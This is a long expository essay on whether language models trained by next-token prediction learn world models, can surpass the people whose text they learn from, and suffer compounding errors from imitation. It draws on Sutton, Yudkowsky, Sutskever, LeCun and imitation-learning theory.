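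For recognizing objects and reading text in images, by contrast, ordinary web pages were the best source of training text, and no narrower category helped consistently. On a test of whether a particular object was present in a picture, the model trained on web pages had its largest advantage with small and medium-sized objects. Han and colleagues think this may be because varied text mentions many things that a description of the main subject would leave out. Perception results also depended more on the choice of vision encoder, and dropped most when the researchers removed the practice questions about perception.

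The effects were fairly small. In the search for the best mixture, average accuracy ranged from 30.7% to 32.7%. In a later comparison of two 7-billion-parameter models, each trained on a trillion tokens, a mixture with more reasoning raised accuracy from 37.3% to 38.6%. Han and colleagues used the same random seed throughout, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. When models explained their answers to visual questions, the share of sound explanations rose from 4.5% to only 9.5% as the proportion of text containing reasoning about code increased from 0% to 100%.

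### Rules about symbols

Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student at Brown University, argues in The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (2025) that none of this requires a model of the physical world. He thinks language models have memorized extremely abstract rules about how symbols behave. Next-token training keeps only what helps with prediction, so if shortcuts are easier to learn than a world model, a network will probably learn the shortcuts. He cites one that researchers found in Othello-GPT, which amounts to "if B4 does not appear before A4 in the list of moves, B4 is empty". This rule works for many games but not all.

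Spiegel also doubts that results from Othello apply to ordinary language. A list of moves determines the entire board, but nobody has shown that a written description determines the state of the physical world. People can play a whole game of Othello with pen and paper, but washing dishes requires handling physical objects.

Spiegel illustrates what he means by rules about symbols with the sentence "The fridge is in the apple." People reject it because they know how big fridges and apples are. A system without that knowledge could put "the fridge" and "the apple" in separate grammatical categories and learn that only the apple can be "in" the fridge. It would need a great many such rules, but a very large body of text could supply them. The system would then reject the sentence without understanding anything about size.

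A model could store a separate rule for each pair of nouns, but that would be an inefficient way to predict text. 10,000 nouns form about 100 million ordered pairs, and a rule for each would take far more storage than 10,000 approximate sizes and one rule for comparing them. The pressure that favours a running count of cups over a list of stories should also favour storing sizes. Spiegel could reply that a stored size is still only a number attached to a symbol. Piantadosi and Hill would probably answer that if the number plays the right role in the model's other judgments, it is at least part of what "size" means.

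Experiments could show whether a model has such a number, though not what to call it. Researchers could look for a representation of size, reduce its value for the fridge, and ask about doorways, suitcases and delivery vans. If the answers all changed together, the model would be using a single fact about fridges, as Othello-GPT does with a disc. If only the sentence about the apple changed, Spiegel's account would fit better. Neither result would show that the model could guide a robot carrying a fridge through a doorway, which also depends on weight, grip and balance.

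## Whether predicting people caps a model at human ability

A language model may represent streets or Othello boards well, but people wrote nearly everything it learned from. Many critics conclude that it can never know more or reason better than those people, and the mathematics of training seems to support that conclusion.

### The distribution-matching argument

Let Q(x) be the probability that human writers produce a text x, and P(x) the probability that the model gives it. The model's average error is the cross-entropy:

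H(Q, P) = −Σₓ Q(x) ln P(x) = H(Q) + D(Q‖P)

H(Q) is the entropy of human text, which the model cannot change. D(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra error from using the wrong probabilities. It is never negative and is zero only when P equals Q, so the error is lowest when the model gives every text exactly the probability with which people write it. According to Finzi and colleagues, many people conclude that a model pretrained on human data can at best match the people who produced it.

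Suppose that 70% of people who complete the sentence "The capital of Australia is" write "Canberra" and 30% write "Sydney". A model that gives these answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average error of 0.61, while one that gives them 0.99 and 0.01 has an average error of 1.39. Training therefore favors the first model, even though the second is right more often than the people whose text it learned from.

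In theory, language models can come close to matching the distribution of their training text. In *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, Cao and Vempala (2025) study recurrent neural networks, which read text one token at a time and update an internal memory. They prove that minimizing next-token error yields a network that continues documents so well that no test program of limited length can distinguish its next k tokens from the real ones. The network must grow with k, but only polynomially, and its size does not depend on the length of the documents.

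The argument's weak point is the step from matching human text to having human ability. The formula specifies the probabilities a perfect learner would assign, but not what the learner would need to know to work them out.

### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, illustrates this with a detective novel in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), a conversation with Nvidia's Jensen Huang. In his example, the detective names the culprit on the last page, and a model that reliably predicts the name must have worked out who did it from the clues. Finzi and colleagues point out that the novel's author need not have solved anything, since an author can choose the murderer first and invent the clues afterwards.

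The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) gives a starker example in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. The internet probably contains a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. A person can write the line "3233, 53, 61" by multiplying 53 by 61, but a model has to factor 3233 to predict the "53" that comes next. Factoring becomes extremely hard when the primes are hundreds of digits long.

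Much writing also records things that the writer did not have to work out. A chemist who reports a yield of 62% has read the figure off an instrument. A model trained on the report has to predict the figure from the description of the method, which the chemist may have been unable to do. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* makes a similar point using doctors' notes. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* explains that such cases are common because people and the rest of the universe together produce text, so a model of text has to cover both.

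Even predicting human errors can require more than human ability. If a pupil keeps forgetting to carry and writes that 27 + 15 = 32, predicting the next wrong answer requires knowing both how to add and what mistake the pupil makes. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who can play an error-prone character without being equally error-prone.

Mainstream language models are already much more accurate than people at guessing the next word, according to *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025). Two reasons the paper highlights are that the models remember more of what they read in training and more of the earlier words in the text. Human performance therefore doesn't limit how well a model can predict text, but better memory is less impressive than the reasoning needed to solve a murder.

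### Objections to Yudkowsky's argument

Several critics agree with Yudkowsky that prediction does not stop at human level but reject part of his reasoning. They object that a task's difficulty is a poor guide to what a system will learn from it. One commenter imagined a game of rock paper scissors in which a player sees an encrypted version of the opponent's move in advance. Perfect play would require breaking the code, but a program that wins a third of its games has learned nothing about codes, however hard the game is.

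Another critic applied the same reasoning to the senses. A brain also learns partly by predicting its input, and predicting every signal from the retina perfectly would be as hard as predicting every word on the internet. If an unlimitedly hard task were enough to produce unlimited ability, people would have that ability too. On this view, ability depends on how a learner uses its limited resources. Random mistakes take too many resources to predict, and the easiest way to predict a systematic mistake may be to copy the reasoning that led to it. That would make the model more of an imitator than Yudkowsky's title suggests.

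A later reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* objected that the essay defends a modest claim, that the training task is prediction, while advertising a bolder one about what the trained models are. Yudkowsky had already told the critic who made the comparison with the senses that he was only answering people who think imitating human text cannot make a model smarter than the text. Another commenter defended the essay by arguing that training to lower the error still rewards better inference after a model has reached human ability. This seems right, and it is enough to logically refute the argument that predicting people caps a model at human ability, though it does not show how far any real model gets.

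Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied to Yudkowsky by asking whether a model does its most useful thinking while working out what a person would say, or by predicting the person's own reasoning. One could test this by asking a model to predict the outcome of a news story directly, then asking it to predict what a person would write while reasoning about the outcome step by step. If the second method gives better forecasts, part of the model's ability comes from copying steps that people use. Christiano expected each method to do better in some respects, because models also have tacit knowledge of news stories that people lack. He agreed that a sufficiently advanced model would not need to copy human reasoning, but expected AI to transform the world well before models reached that point.

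### Experiments with hidden inputs

Finzi and colleagues tested the gap between writing and predicting in small artificial worlds. A program draws a random input Z, computes a result f(Z), and then deletes h pieces of the input. A network has to predict the result from what remains. The program never has to recover the deleted pieces, because it computes the result from the full input.

In one experiment, Z was a row of 32 cells, each containing 0 or 1. The program updated the row four times using a fixed rule, Rule 30, in which each cell's new value depends on its old value and those of its two neighbours. It then hid the first h cells of the original row, leaving 2ʰ possible starting rows. A predictor could apply the rule to all of them and discard those that disagree with the result as it appears, one cell at a time. If two cells are hidden, the first cell of the result might eliminate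 two of the four candidates and a later cell a third, leaving one that determines the rest of the result.

The networks' total error fell to h bits, the lowest any predictor could reach, because the hidden cells were random. But the computation they needed to get there grew exponentially with h, as it would if they were checking every candidate. Each hidden cell doubles the number of candidates, so ten cells give 1,024 and forty give about a trillion.

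The other experiment was easier. The program filled a table with random probabilities of each of eight symbols following any given symbol, and used it to generate a sequence of 512 symbols. It then hid the table's entries for h of the symbols. The network can look up the probabilities that are still in the table and estimate the hidden ones from the sequence so far. If D has appeared 20 times and B came next 15 times, the probability that B follows D is about 0.75.

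The networks first learned to use the table and later learned to estimate from the sequence. Whenever only some entries were missing, the networks' final error matched the lowest achievable by combining the two methods. These mixed cases also had higher epiplexity, or learnable structure, than cases with a complete or entirely hidden table. The program that generated the sequences never estimates anything, so the networks had learned a method of inference that the program doesn't use.

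Finzi and colleagues argue that, unlike a program that only generates data, any model trained to assign probabilities to existing data has to work backwards from the data to its causes, whether or not it predicts from left to right. They also suspect, but have not proved, that there is no fixed limit to how much longer the best predictor's program can be than the generator's.

A learner with limited computation may even need concepts that the generator lacks. In another experiment, networks predicted the result of applying a different simple rule, Rule 54, many times. Applying the rule step by step would give the exact answer, but a network that had to produce the final row directly could not work that way. With more training it learned more structure, probably including shapes that travel along the row and what happens when they collide. A network that wrote out the intermediate rows did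 worse at first, but past a certain amount of computation it suddenly did better, probably because it had found the simple rule.

These results support both Yudkowsky and the critics. The networks learned to infer information the generator already had, as Sutskever's reader infers who the murderer is. But if text hides its causes as thoroughly as a good cipher does, it resembles Rule 30 with a great many hidden cells, and a real model would treat it as random. Detective novels should be more like the sequences of symbols, because the author leaves clues.

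### Averaging out mistakes

A model can also outperform its sources without any such inference. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), an early study of this, defines the term as earning a higher average reward than the best of the experts who produced the training data. It first proves a version of the ceiling argument. If every expert is equally likely to answer each question, a perfect learner's probabilities are the average of the experts' probabilities. Experts who are right 50%, 60% and 70% of the time therefore produce a model that is right 60% of the time, and no model trained this way can be right more often than its best expert.

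However, a developer does not have to use the probabilities as they are. A setting called temperature, τ, changes them before the program picks an answer:

new probability of y = p(y)^(1/τ) / Σ p(y′)^(1/τ)

At a temperature of 1 nothing changes. As the temperature approaches zero, the most likely answer takes nearly all the probability.

Suppose three chess players face the same three positions, and each blunders in a different one and plays the best move in the other two. A model that learns to predict their moves gives the best move a probability of 2/3 in every position. At temperature 1, it plays as well as any one of the players. At temperature 0.5, it plays the best move with probability (2/3)² / ((2/3)² + (1/3)²), or 80%. As the temperature approaches 0, its choice approaches the players' majority vote, which is right in all three positions.

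The vote fails if the players share a weakness. If two of the three fall for the same trap, lowering the temperature makes the model fall for it almost every time.

| Temperature | Chance of the best move if one of three blunders | Chance of the best move if two of three make the same blunder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea by training networks of 50 million parameters to predict the moves of human games from Lichess, without giving them the board or the rules. One network learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from players rated up to 1300 and a third from players rated up to 1500. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two played at a rating of about 1500, well above anyone in their training data. At temperature 1, they played no better than the players they learned from, as expected from the proof.

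Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. For the network trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature raised the chance of winning, as judged by the chess program Stockfish, by about 2 percentage points on average but by more than 5 in some positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 23% to 30%. This fits the idea that weak players choose reasonable moves most of the time and lose through occasional blunders, which a vote removes.

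The network trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues think its data were too uniform, and they found that stronger players vary less in the moves they choose in common positions. A player rated 1000 may play like a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but random mistakes don't explain the difference between a 1500 player and a 2000 player. Stronger players know things that weaker players don't, and a vote among weaker players can't supply that knowledge. Zhang and colleagues therefore say their result is not evidence that a model can find solutions that human experts can't.

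### Combining what different people know

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on text by simulated experts writing about a fictional world, which let the researchers control exactly what each expert knew. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, a model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0, but its accuracy stayed close to 20% at temperature 1. Most statements about any fact were wrong, but the errors were scattered across many different answers, so the right answer was usually the most common one.

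Real misconceptions are rarely scattered enough for a vote to cancel them out. If most people thought that Sydney was the capital of Australia, a vote would pick Sydney. Abreu and colleagues show that a model can still surpass its sources if people write more about what they know. Suppose a lawyer is right about law 90% of the time and about medicine 30% of the time, while a doctor is the reverse. Each is right 60% of the time overall. If the lawyer writes 80% of the text about law and the doctor writes 80% of the text about medicine, a model that copies the average is right 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78% of the time in both subjects. It beats both of them overall, even at temperature 1. Zhang and colleagues' proof doesn't rule this out because it assumes that every expert is equally likely to answer each question.

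In the experiments, the experts knew as little as 1% of the facts and shared misconceptions about the rest. The model's accuracy was nearly perfect when there were enough experts and they mostly kept to their own subjects. It fell when the experts wrote more about subjects they did not know.

The most demanding test used questions that no single expert could answer. One expert might know where a person was born and another which river runs through that town, but naming the river at the person's birthplace requires both facts. A model with a billion parameters learned the individual facts almost perfectly, but it got only 34% of these questions right when it had to answer immediately, compared with 20% for simple guessing strategies. Varied phrasing in the training text raised this to 37%. Accuracy rose above 60% when the model could write down the intermediate fact first.

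That last improvement bears on Christiano's question. By naming the town before the river, the model splits a question that nobody could answer into two questions, each of which somebody could answer. Copying the way people reason on paper was much more effective here than predicting the answer directly. The result also shows how a model can go beyond all of its sources by taking steps that are each familiar. But Abreu and colleagues' world is simple, and their framework does not cover what they call "skill discovery".

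### What a model knows and what it writes

A pretrained model may contain more information than its output shows. Sutskever told Huang that such a model in effect predicts how a random piece of internet text with a given beginning would continue. If the beginning looks like a chess game between two weak players, the best prediction includes blunders, even if the network's internal activity contains enough information to avoid them. Zhang and colleagues plotted their chess network's activity and found that it reflected which side was ahead. The training records included the results of the games, and tracking the advantage would have helped the network predict those results.

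Predicting a detective novel also takes a different ability from writing one. To predict the last page, the model has to solve the case, whereas to write a new novel in the same style, it only needs to do what the author did. Someone who judged a model only by the novels it wrote could therefore underestimate how well it reasons from clues. The same mistake underlies the ceiling argument, which takes the quality of typical human text as a limit on what the model has learned.

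Patel put the ceiling argument to Sutskever in a 2023 interview. Sutskever suggested asking the model what a person with great insight, wisdom and capability would do. Even if no such person exists, he said, a model that has learned how people's characteristics shape their behaviour might be able to extrapolate, "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree". When Patel asked where the insight would come from, Sutskever answered that it would come from the data of ordinary people.

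However, most text that presents itself as the work of an unmatched genius was written by an ordinary novelist or a crank, so the likeliest continuation, which an accurate predictor would favor, is not especially brilliant. And if a prompt is unlike anything in the training data, matching the distribution of human text does not determine what the model should write. The output then depends on how the model generalizes. When Patel interviewed Sutskever again in November 2025, they discussed why people generalize better than models do.

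Developers do not have to rely on prompts, since they can use reinforcement learning to reward a model for correct answers instead of typical ones. In 2024, a reviewer of Yudkowsky's essay said the question of what pure text prediction can achieve was academic, because developers were already training models in other ways.

### Facts that leave no trace

Learning from text does impose one limit. If a fact had no effect on the text, and nothing affected both, then the text contains no information about the fact and can't help a model guess it. For example, if somebody tossed a coin in 1850 and told no one how it landed, no amount of text or computation will recover the result.

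This ceiling is higher than it may appear, because a fact can leave traces even if nobody has written it down or known it. Astronomers' records of Uranus contained evidence of Neptune before anyone had identified the planet, and Urbain Le Verrier used the irregularities in Uranus's orbit to calculate where to look. In the Rule 30 experiment, the hidden cells left traces in the result, although finding them took a lot of computation. Mathematics is an extreme case. As Finzi and colleagues note, mathematicians derive new knowledge from axioms without any outside information, so proving a new theorem may take more reasoning but no more data.

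Published chemistry and past trials might be enough to predict some of a new drug's side effects. Others may depend on a liver reaction that nobody has measured and that hasn't affected anything people have recorded. A pharmacologist who has read the same papers as a model couldn't predict those either, but can test the drug on a sample of liver cells.

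## What is lost by learning from records instead of acting

A pharmacologist who tests a drug on liver cells learns something that existing papers did not contain, and chooses the drug, the dose and the cells. A learner that only reads records depends on the questions other people chose to ask. Richard Sutton thinks this dependence is the basic mistake in trying to build intelligence from language models.

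### Sutton's argument

Sutton made the case to Patel in four steps in September 2025. He first claimed that language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. This is too strong as a general claim, because the network trained on random routes through Manhattan learned to predict where most turns lead.

The second step in Sutton's argument is that language models have no goals. He follows the computer scientist John McCarthy in defining intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings reward. Patel suggested that a language model's goal is to predict the next token, but Sutton replied that this cannot be a goal because predicting tokens does not influence which tokens arrive. Without a goal, he argued, there is no right thing to say. He concluded that what a model learns from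 text cannot even serve as prior knowledge, because prior knowledge is a first guess at a truth the learner can later check.

This step treats actions and predictions alike, although Sutton separates them elsewhere in the interview. He says a learner building a model of the world predicts what will happen and then sees what does happen, and this check needs no reward. A chemist's report of a measured yield gives a language model a second-hand version of this check, but only for the experiment the chemist ran. Sutton's argument is stronger when applied to what a model should say, because pretraining's only standard for that is resemblance to what people wrote.

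Third, Sutton argued that a system that does not change when it is surprised has not really made a prediction. Patel pointed out that a model can be asked what a user is likely to say next. Sutton agreed that it would produce an answer, but said that nothing in it would change if the user said something else. Patel countered that models working on a mathematics problem often switch approaches when one is failing. That kind of change, like a model's response to an error message, can last for the rest of the session, but it does not meet Sutton's objection because the next session starts from the same weights.

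Sutton wants the weights to change because he thinks the world is so much larger than any learner that nobody can teach the learner everything in advance. He calls this the big world hypothesis. For example, a new employee has to find out what a particular client likes, which the training data could not have included.

The last step in the argument is Sutton's claim that imitation is not a basic process of animal learning. He said psychologists recognise basic processes for prediction and trial-and-error control but none for imitation, and that supervised learning does not happen in nature. Squirrels, for example, learn about the world without going to school. In his view, anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

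### Patel's replies

Patel answered the last point by citing the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Hunting a seal in the Arctic involves many steps, from making the bait to preparing the meat so that it does not poison anyone, and no individual could reason them all out. Young hunters have to copy their elders and perhaps make small changes. Sutton agreed, so they disagree less about the facts than about what needs explaining. Patel wants to know how people came to make semiconductors, while Sutton wants to know what people share with other mammals.

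In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel added that imitation is a form of reinforcement learning in which each episode lasts one token. The model guesses a token and receives a reward that depends on how well it predicted the real one. The mathematics partly supports this. Suppose that the model gives the real token y a probability p(y), picks a token at random from its own probabilities, and gets a reward of 1 if it picked y and 0 otherwise. The average change that reinforcement learning makes to the weights is then proportional to

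p(y) × ∇ln p(y)

where ∇ln p(y) is the change that ordinary pretraining would make. Both methods push the weights in the same direction. The difference is in the size of the push: if the model gave the real token a probability of 0.01, reinforcement learning would move the weights only a hundredth as far.

In pretraining, the text continues from the token in the record, whatever the model predicted. If the model predicts that a falling cup "sang", it never has to continue a story in which the cup sang, so it gets no practice dealing with the results of its own choices.

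Patel's main reply, which does not depend on this comparison, is that even if a language model is only a model of people, it may be a good starting point for learning from results. He borrows Ilya Sutskever's comparison of pretraining data to fossil fuels, which will run out but were needed to get from water wheels to solar panels. Sutton had already granted in the interview that starting from human knowledge need not be harmful in principle, but he said that in practice researchers become attached to it and lose to people whose methods make better use of computation. He was generalising from the history of AI, and the pattern may or may not hold this time. Patel agrees that language models lack continual learning, need far too much data and depend on a supply of human writing that will run short.

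### Sutton's position in 2026

In Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the two researchers object that language models stop learning once people start using them. Sutton calls the models an amazing breakthrough that amounts to 20 or 25 percent of intelligence, and says prior knowledge and learning should work together. Javed does not object to any amount of pretraining. According to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, they left Keen Technologies in July 2026 to found Oak Lab, which aims to build agents that learn continually from their own experience.

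This sounds closer to Patel's view than the 2025 interview did, but the practical plan has changed less. Javed does not think developers could simply keep updating an existing language model with Oak Lab's algorithms. Updating a network on a single example tends to damage what it has already learned. Sutton proposes to fix this by giving every weight its own learning speed, which the network also has to learn, and by regularly adding new units with random weights. Javed therefore expects to train a new model from scratch. He accepts that the coding tool Cursor already updates some models from use, but notes that it pools data from many users, so no individual can teach the model something of their own.

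To explain the limits of imitation, Sutton also told Sequoia Capital that a teacher can tell a pupil that the capital of France is Paris, but cannot supply the muscle movements for saying "Paris". The pupil hears a sound and has to discover which movements produce it. Javed added that copying Sutton's movements exactly would make a different sound, because their mouths differ.

Learning by copying is much harder for a body than for a language model. A language model can copy its examples directly because both its examples and its outputs are tokens. A robot that watches a person sees the movements but not the motor commands it needs to reproduce them. Young zebra finches are an intermediate case. They memorise an adult's song, then practise for weeks until their own singing matches it. Imitation does therefore occur in nature, but the adult's song only gives the bird a target, and the bird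 has to find the right movements by trying.

At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference that July, Sutton used "model" only for something that predicts the consequences of choices, such as whether taking a certain job would make a person happy (Hu Hanyan, 2026, *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*, "Turing Award winner Richard Sutton"). He conceded that nobody can yet build the full architecture he has in mind. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports that he also applies his argument to science. He argues that discovery requires producing variations, testing them and keeping the ones that work, and that generative models alone don't do the testing. That objection is weaker where a program can test the results. Sutton has long exempted mathematics for a related reason, because its consequences can be calculated, while those of the physical world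 have to be learned.

### How an imitator's errors grow

The theory of imitation learning makes part of Sutton's complaint precise. Suppose a program learns to steer by copying a human driver. In the situations the driver gets into, the program picks the wrong action with probability ε at each step. When it drives by itself, one wrong action can take it to the edge of the road, where it has no examples to copy because the driver never went there. It may then get every later step wrong.

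Over T steps, the chance that the first mistake happens at a given step is at most ε, because until then the program has been in situations like the driver's. After it, at most T steps can go wrong. Adding up the T steps gives

extra mistakes ≤ T × ε × T = εT²

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is 10 mistakes. If the program could recover from each mistake immediately, the expected number would be εT, or 0.1. The bound is somewhat pessimistic, since a mistake halfway through a drive can lead to more mistakes only in the second half. The table compares the bound with the expected number of mistakes for a program that never recovers.

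| Steps | Recovers at once (εT) | Never recovers | Bound (εT²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that the growth with T² is real, because there are problems in which an imitator does this badly. Their remedy, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), gives the learner examples from the situations that its own mistakes lead to. First the expert drives, and the program learns from the recording. Then the program drives, and the expert marks what the right action would have been in every situation it reached. The developers add these corrections to the data, train the program again on everything and repeat. After enough rounds, some version of the program satisfies

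extra cost ≤ uεT + a constant

The quantity u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total number of mistakes if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If an expert could get back to the middle of the road within five steps, u would be about 5, and the 10 mistakes in the example would become 0.5 plus the constant. If a single mistake sends the car over a cliff, u can be as large as T and DAgger's advantage disappears. DAgger's ε is also a different error rate from plain imitation's, because it is measured in the learner's own situations rather than the expert's, and these may be harder to handle.

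Ross and colleagues found that DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering in the racing game Super Tux Kart and at playing Super Mario Bros. But DAgger gives the learner no reward or goal of its own, and an expert still provides every right answer. Much of what an imitator lacks is therefore experience of its own mistakes, which is less than the stream of sensation, action and reward that Sutton describes.

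### LeCun's exponential

LeCun argued in a 2023 post that a similar process dooms language models. If each token has a probability e of being wrong, the chance that an answer of n tokens contains no error is

(1 − e)ⁿ

If each token has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a 100-token answer has a 37% chance of containing no errors, and a 1,000-token answer has a 0.004% chance.

The formula is correct if e is the chance that a token ruins the answer for good and every token carries the same risk. It doesn't determine how large e is. A model that writes a working program of 10,000 tokens half the time must have an average e of about 0.007%, and cutting that by a factor of ten would let it write programs ten times as long at the same success rate. The argument therefore limits length only for a given model, unless something stops e from falling.

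The assumption that every token is equally likely to be wrong is doubtful. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) divides tokens into a few that matter and many that the surrounding text almost determines. It cites a measurement that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context. If only those tokens can go wrong, each with a 1% chance, a 1,000-token answer has about 90 of them and is right about 40% of the time, compared with 0.004% if every token carried that risk.

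Arbuzov and colleagues go further and suggest that the number of risky tokens grows more slowly than the length of the answer, or even stops growing. The 9% figure does not show this, because if the share stays at 9%, the chance of success still falls exponentially as the answer gets longer, though about eleven times more slowly than if every token were risky. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured the number of risky tokens and both error rates together on one benchmark.

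Their evidence on repeated attempts is more useful. Asking a model to solve a problem several times and taking the most common answer raised accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points. Like the vote among chess players, this works only when the attempts go wrong in different ways, so it does not help when the model lacks a fact.

Models can also correct themselves. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), which makes a newer argument about compounding errors, explicitly assumes the opposite, that adding more tokens never brings a wrong answer closer to a right one. This is true when somebody runs a program exactly as the model first wrote it, but not when the model sees three tests fail and fixes the bug.

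Suppose that a model on the right track has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step and that, once wrong, it has a 10% chance at each step of noticing and repairing the error (the figures are invented). In the long run, it is on the right track at 0.1/(0.1 + 0.01), or about 91%, of steps, however long the task lasts. If it never repairs its errors, that share falls towards zero, as LeCun predicts. It is therefore useful to measure how often models notice their mistakes, especially those that produce no error message.

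### Better bounds, and where they fail

The εT² bound starts from an error rate per step. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra instead consider the chance that the imitator departs from the expert at any point in a run. Training with logarithmic loss, as language models do, fits the probability of complete sequences, so it limits this chance directly. The imitator and the expert face the same situations until the first departure, so the chance of a departure is the same whether it is measured on the expert's runs or the imitator's. This removes the extra factor of T.

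For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, the result is

expected loss ≤ 8R × ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

R is the largest total reward for a run, |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from, n is the number of demonstrations, and δ is a small probability that the bound fails. With a million possible policies, 100,000 demonstrations, δ = 0.01 and a reward of 1 for a correct answer, the expected loss is at most 0.0015. The length of the run does not appear in the bound, so the result is the same for 100 steps and for 10,000.

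The learner must use the same network at every step, as language models do, and one of its policies must match the expert exactly. People do not always continue a text in the same way, and for experts who vary, Foster and colleagues prove a weaker bound that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. This bound still does not depend on the length of a run if the reward is for the run as a whole.

The experiments mostly agreed with the theory. Imitators did not get worse at longer tasks when they copied a simulated walking figure or a player of the Atari game BeamRider. They did get worse when they had to close nested brackets in the right order, apparently because longer strings require a more complicated expert.

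Language models don't meet the requirement that the learner can match the expert, because no network of practical size can match everything people write. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, prove that errors can grow with length again when this requirement isn't met. In some cases, the best available model has a squared error of ε² over whole sequences, but next-token prediction picks one with an error of about ε²H, where H is the sequence length. If ε² is 0.0001 and the sequence is 1,000 tokens long, the best model has an error of 0.0001 and the one picked has an error of roughly 0.1.

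No training target that simply adds up errors token by token can avoid this growth in general, including those used in methods like DAgger. Other methods avoid it in principle, but Rohatgi and colleagues show that even for a simple class of models, no efficient method can do much better unless a standard cryptographic assumption is false. LeCun's worry therefore holds in a milder form, with error growing in proportion to length in bad cases rather than the chance of success falling exponentially.

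Errors can grow exponentially when a model learns to control physical movement by imitation, which makes records of movement harder to learn from than text in this respect. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that this can happen even when the system being controlled is stable. An imitator can reproduce an expert's token exactly, but it almost never matches a steering angle exactly, and its responses to its own tiny deviations can enlarge them. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), changing the learning procedure cannot remove the problem. The paper's remedies are to have the robot commit to several actions at a time and to collect data that stray from the expert's usual path.

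### Records that mislead

More demonstrations do not fix every failure of imitation. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a program that learns to drive from recordings made by a camera inside the car. The camera can see a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes, so the program learns to brake when the light is on. When it drives on its own, it never starts braking, because the light comes on only after it brakes. Without the dashboard in view, the program would have had to learn to brake in response to what was on the road, such as a pedestrian.

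Even many more recordings of the same driver would not expose the mistake, since the light predicts braking in those too. De Haan and colleagues produced the same effect in Atari games by showing the player's previous action on the screen, and the imitators played worse with this extra information. The case for acting is clearest here, because a few trials in the game, or a few questions to the expert, were enough to find out which features mattered.

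The opposite problem arises when the demonstrator knows more than the imitator can see. *Shaking the Foundations* (Ortega et al., 2021) calls the result a delusion. For example, suppose an infection is equally likely to be bacterial or viral. Doctors look at a scan that the medical records leave out, and give antibiotics in 90% of bacterial cases and 10% of viral ones. A model that reads "antibiotics" in a record should infer a 90% chance that the infection is bacterial, because the doctor saw the scan.

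Now the model treats a patient without seeing the scan and picks antibiotics more or less at random. Its own choice contains no information about the infection, so the probability that the infection is bacterial should stay at 50%. But if the model treats its choice as evidence, as it did the doctors' choices, it will raise the probability to 90%. Suppose the patient then fails to improve, which is four times as likely with a virus. The probability should fall to 20%, but a model that has made this mistake will put it at 69% and continue with the antibiotics (the figures are invented).

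The model in this example predicts the records perfectly, so training it longer on them would not help. Ortega and colleagues propose treating the model's own actions as causal interventions, which change what happens afterwards but give no evidence about what was already the case. They show that a model can learn to treat its actions this way if its training includes corrections to actions it chose itself, as in DAgger.

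Something similar could happen when a language model writes that it has checked a calculation. People who write this have usually done the check, so in the training text the sentence is good evidence that the calculation is right, but in the model's own output it is evidence only if the model did the check. Running a program and reading the result avoids this problem, because the result comes from outside the model.

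### Learning to experiment from records

A learner that cannot act cannot seek out the information it needs. Foster and colleagues construct a problem in which one situation would immediately reveal how the expert behaves, but the expert never visits it. An imitator that has only recordings of the expert cannot learn this information, and ordinary DAgger does no better because it does not seek out the situation. A learner that deliberately visits the situation needs only a few attempts.

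However, a learner might learn to experiment from records of other people experimenting. In *Passive Learning of Active Causal Strategies in Agents and Language Models*, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained agents to imitate an expert in small artificial worlds where some variables affected others. In each world, the expert first changed variables to see what happened, then used what it had found to reach a goal. The agents never acted during training, but when they were later able to act in new worlds, they ran their own experiments and used causal links that had never appeared in the training data.

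They had learned a procedure and discovered the new facts by following it. The same study found that language models could do this after reading a few examples of experiments, if the examples included explanations and reasoning. In a more complicated environment, explanations also helped agents work out which feature mattered when the training data alone was not enough to tell. People write many explanations of this kind, in repair manuals as well as scientific papers.

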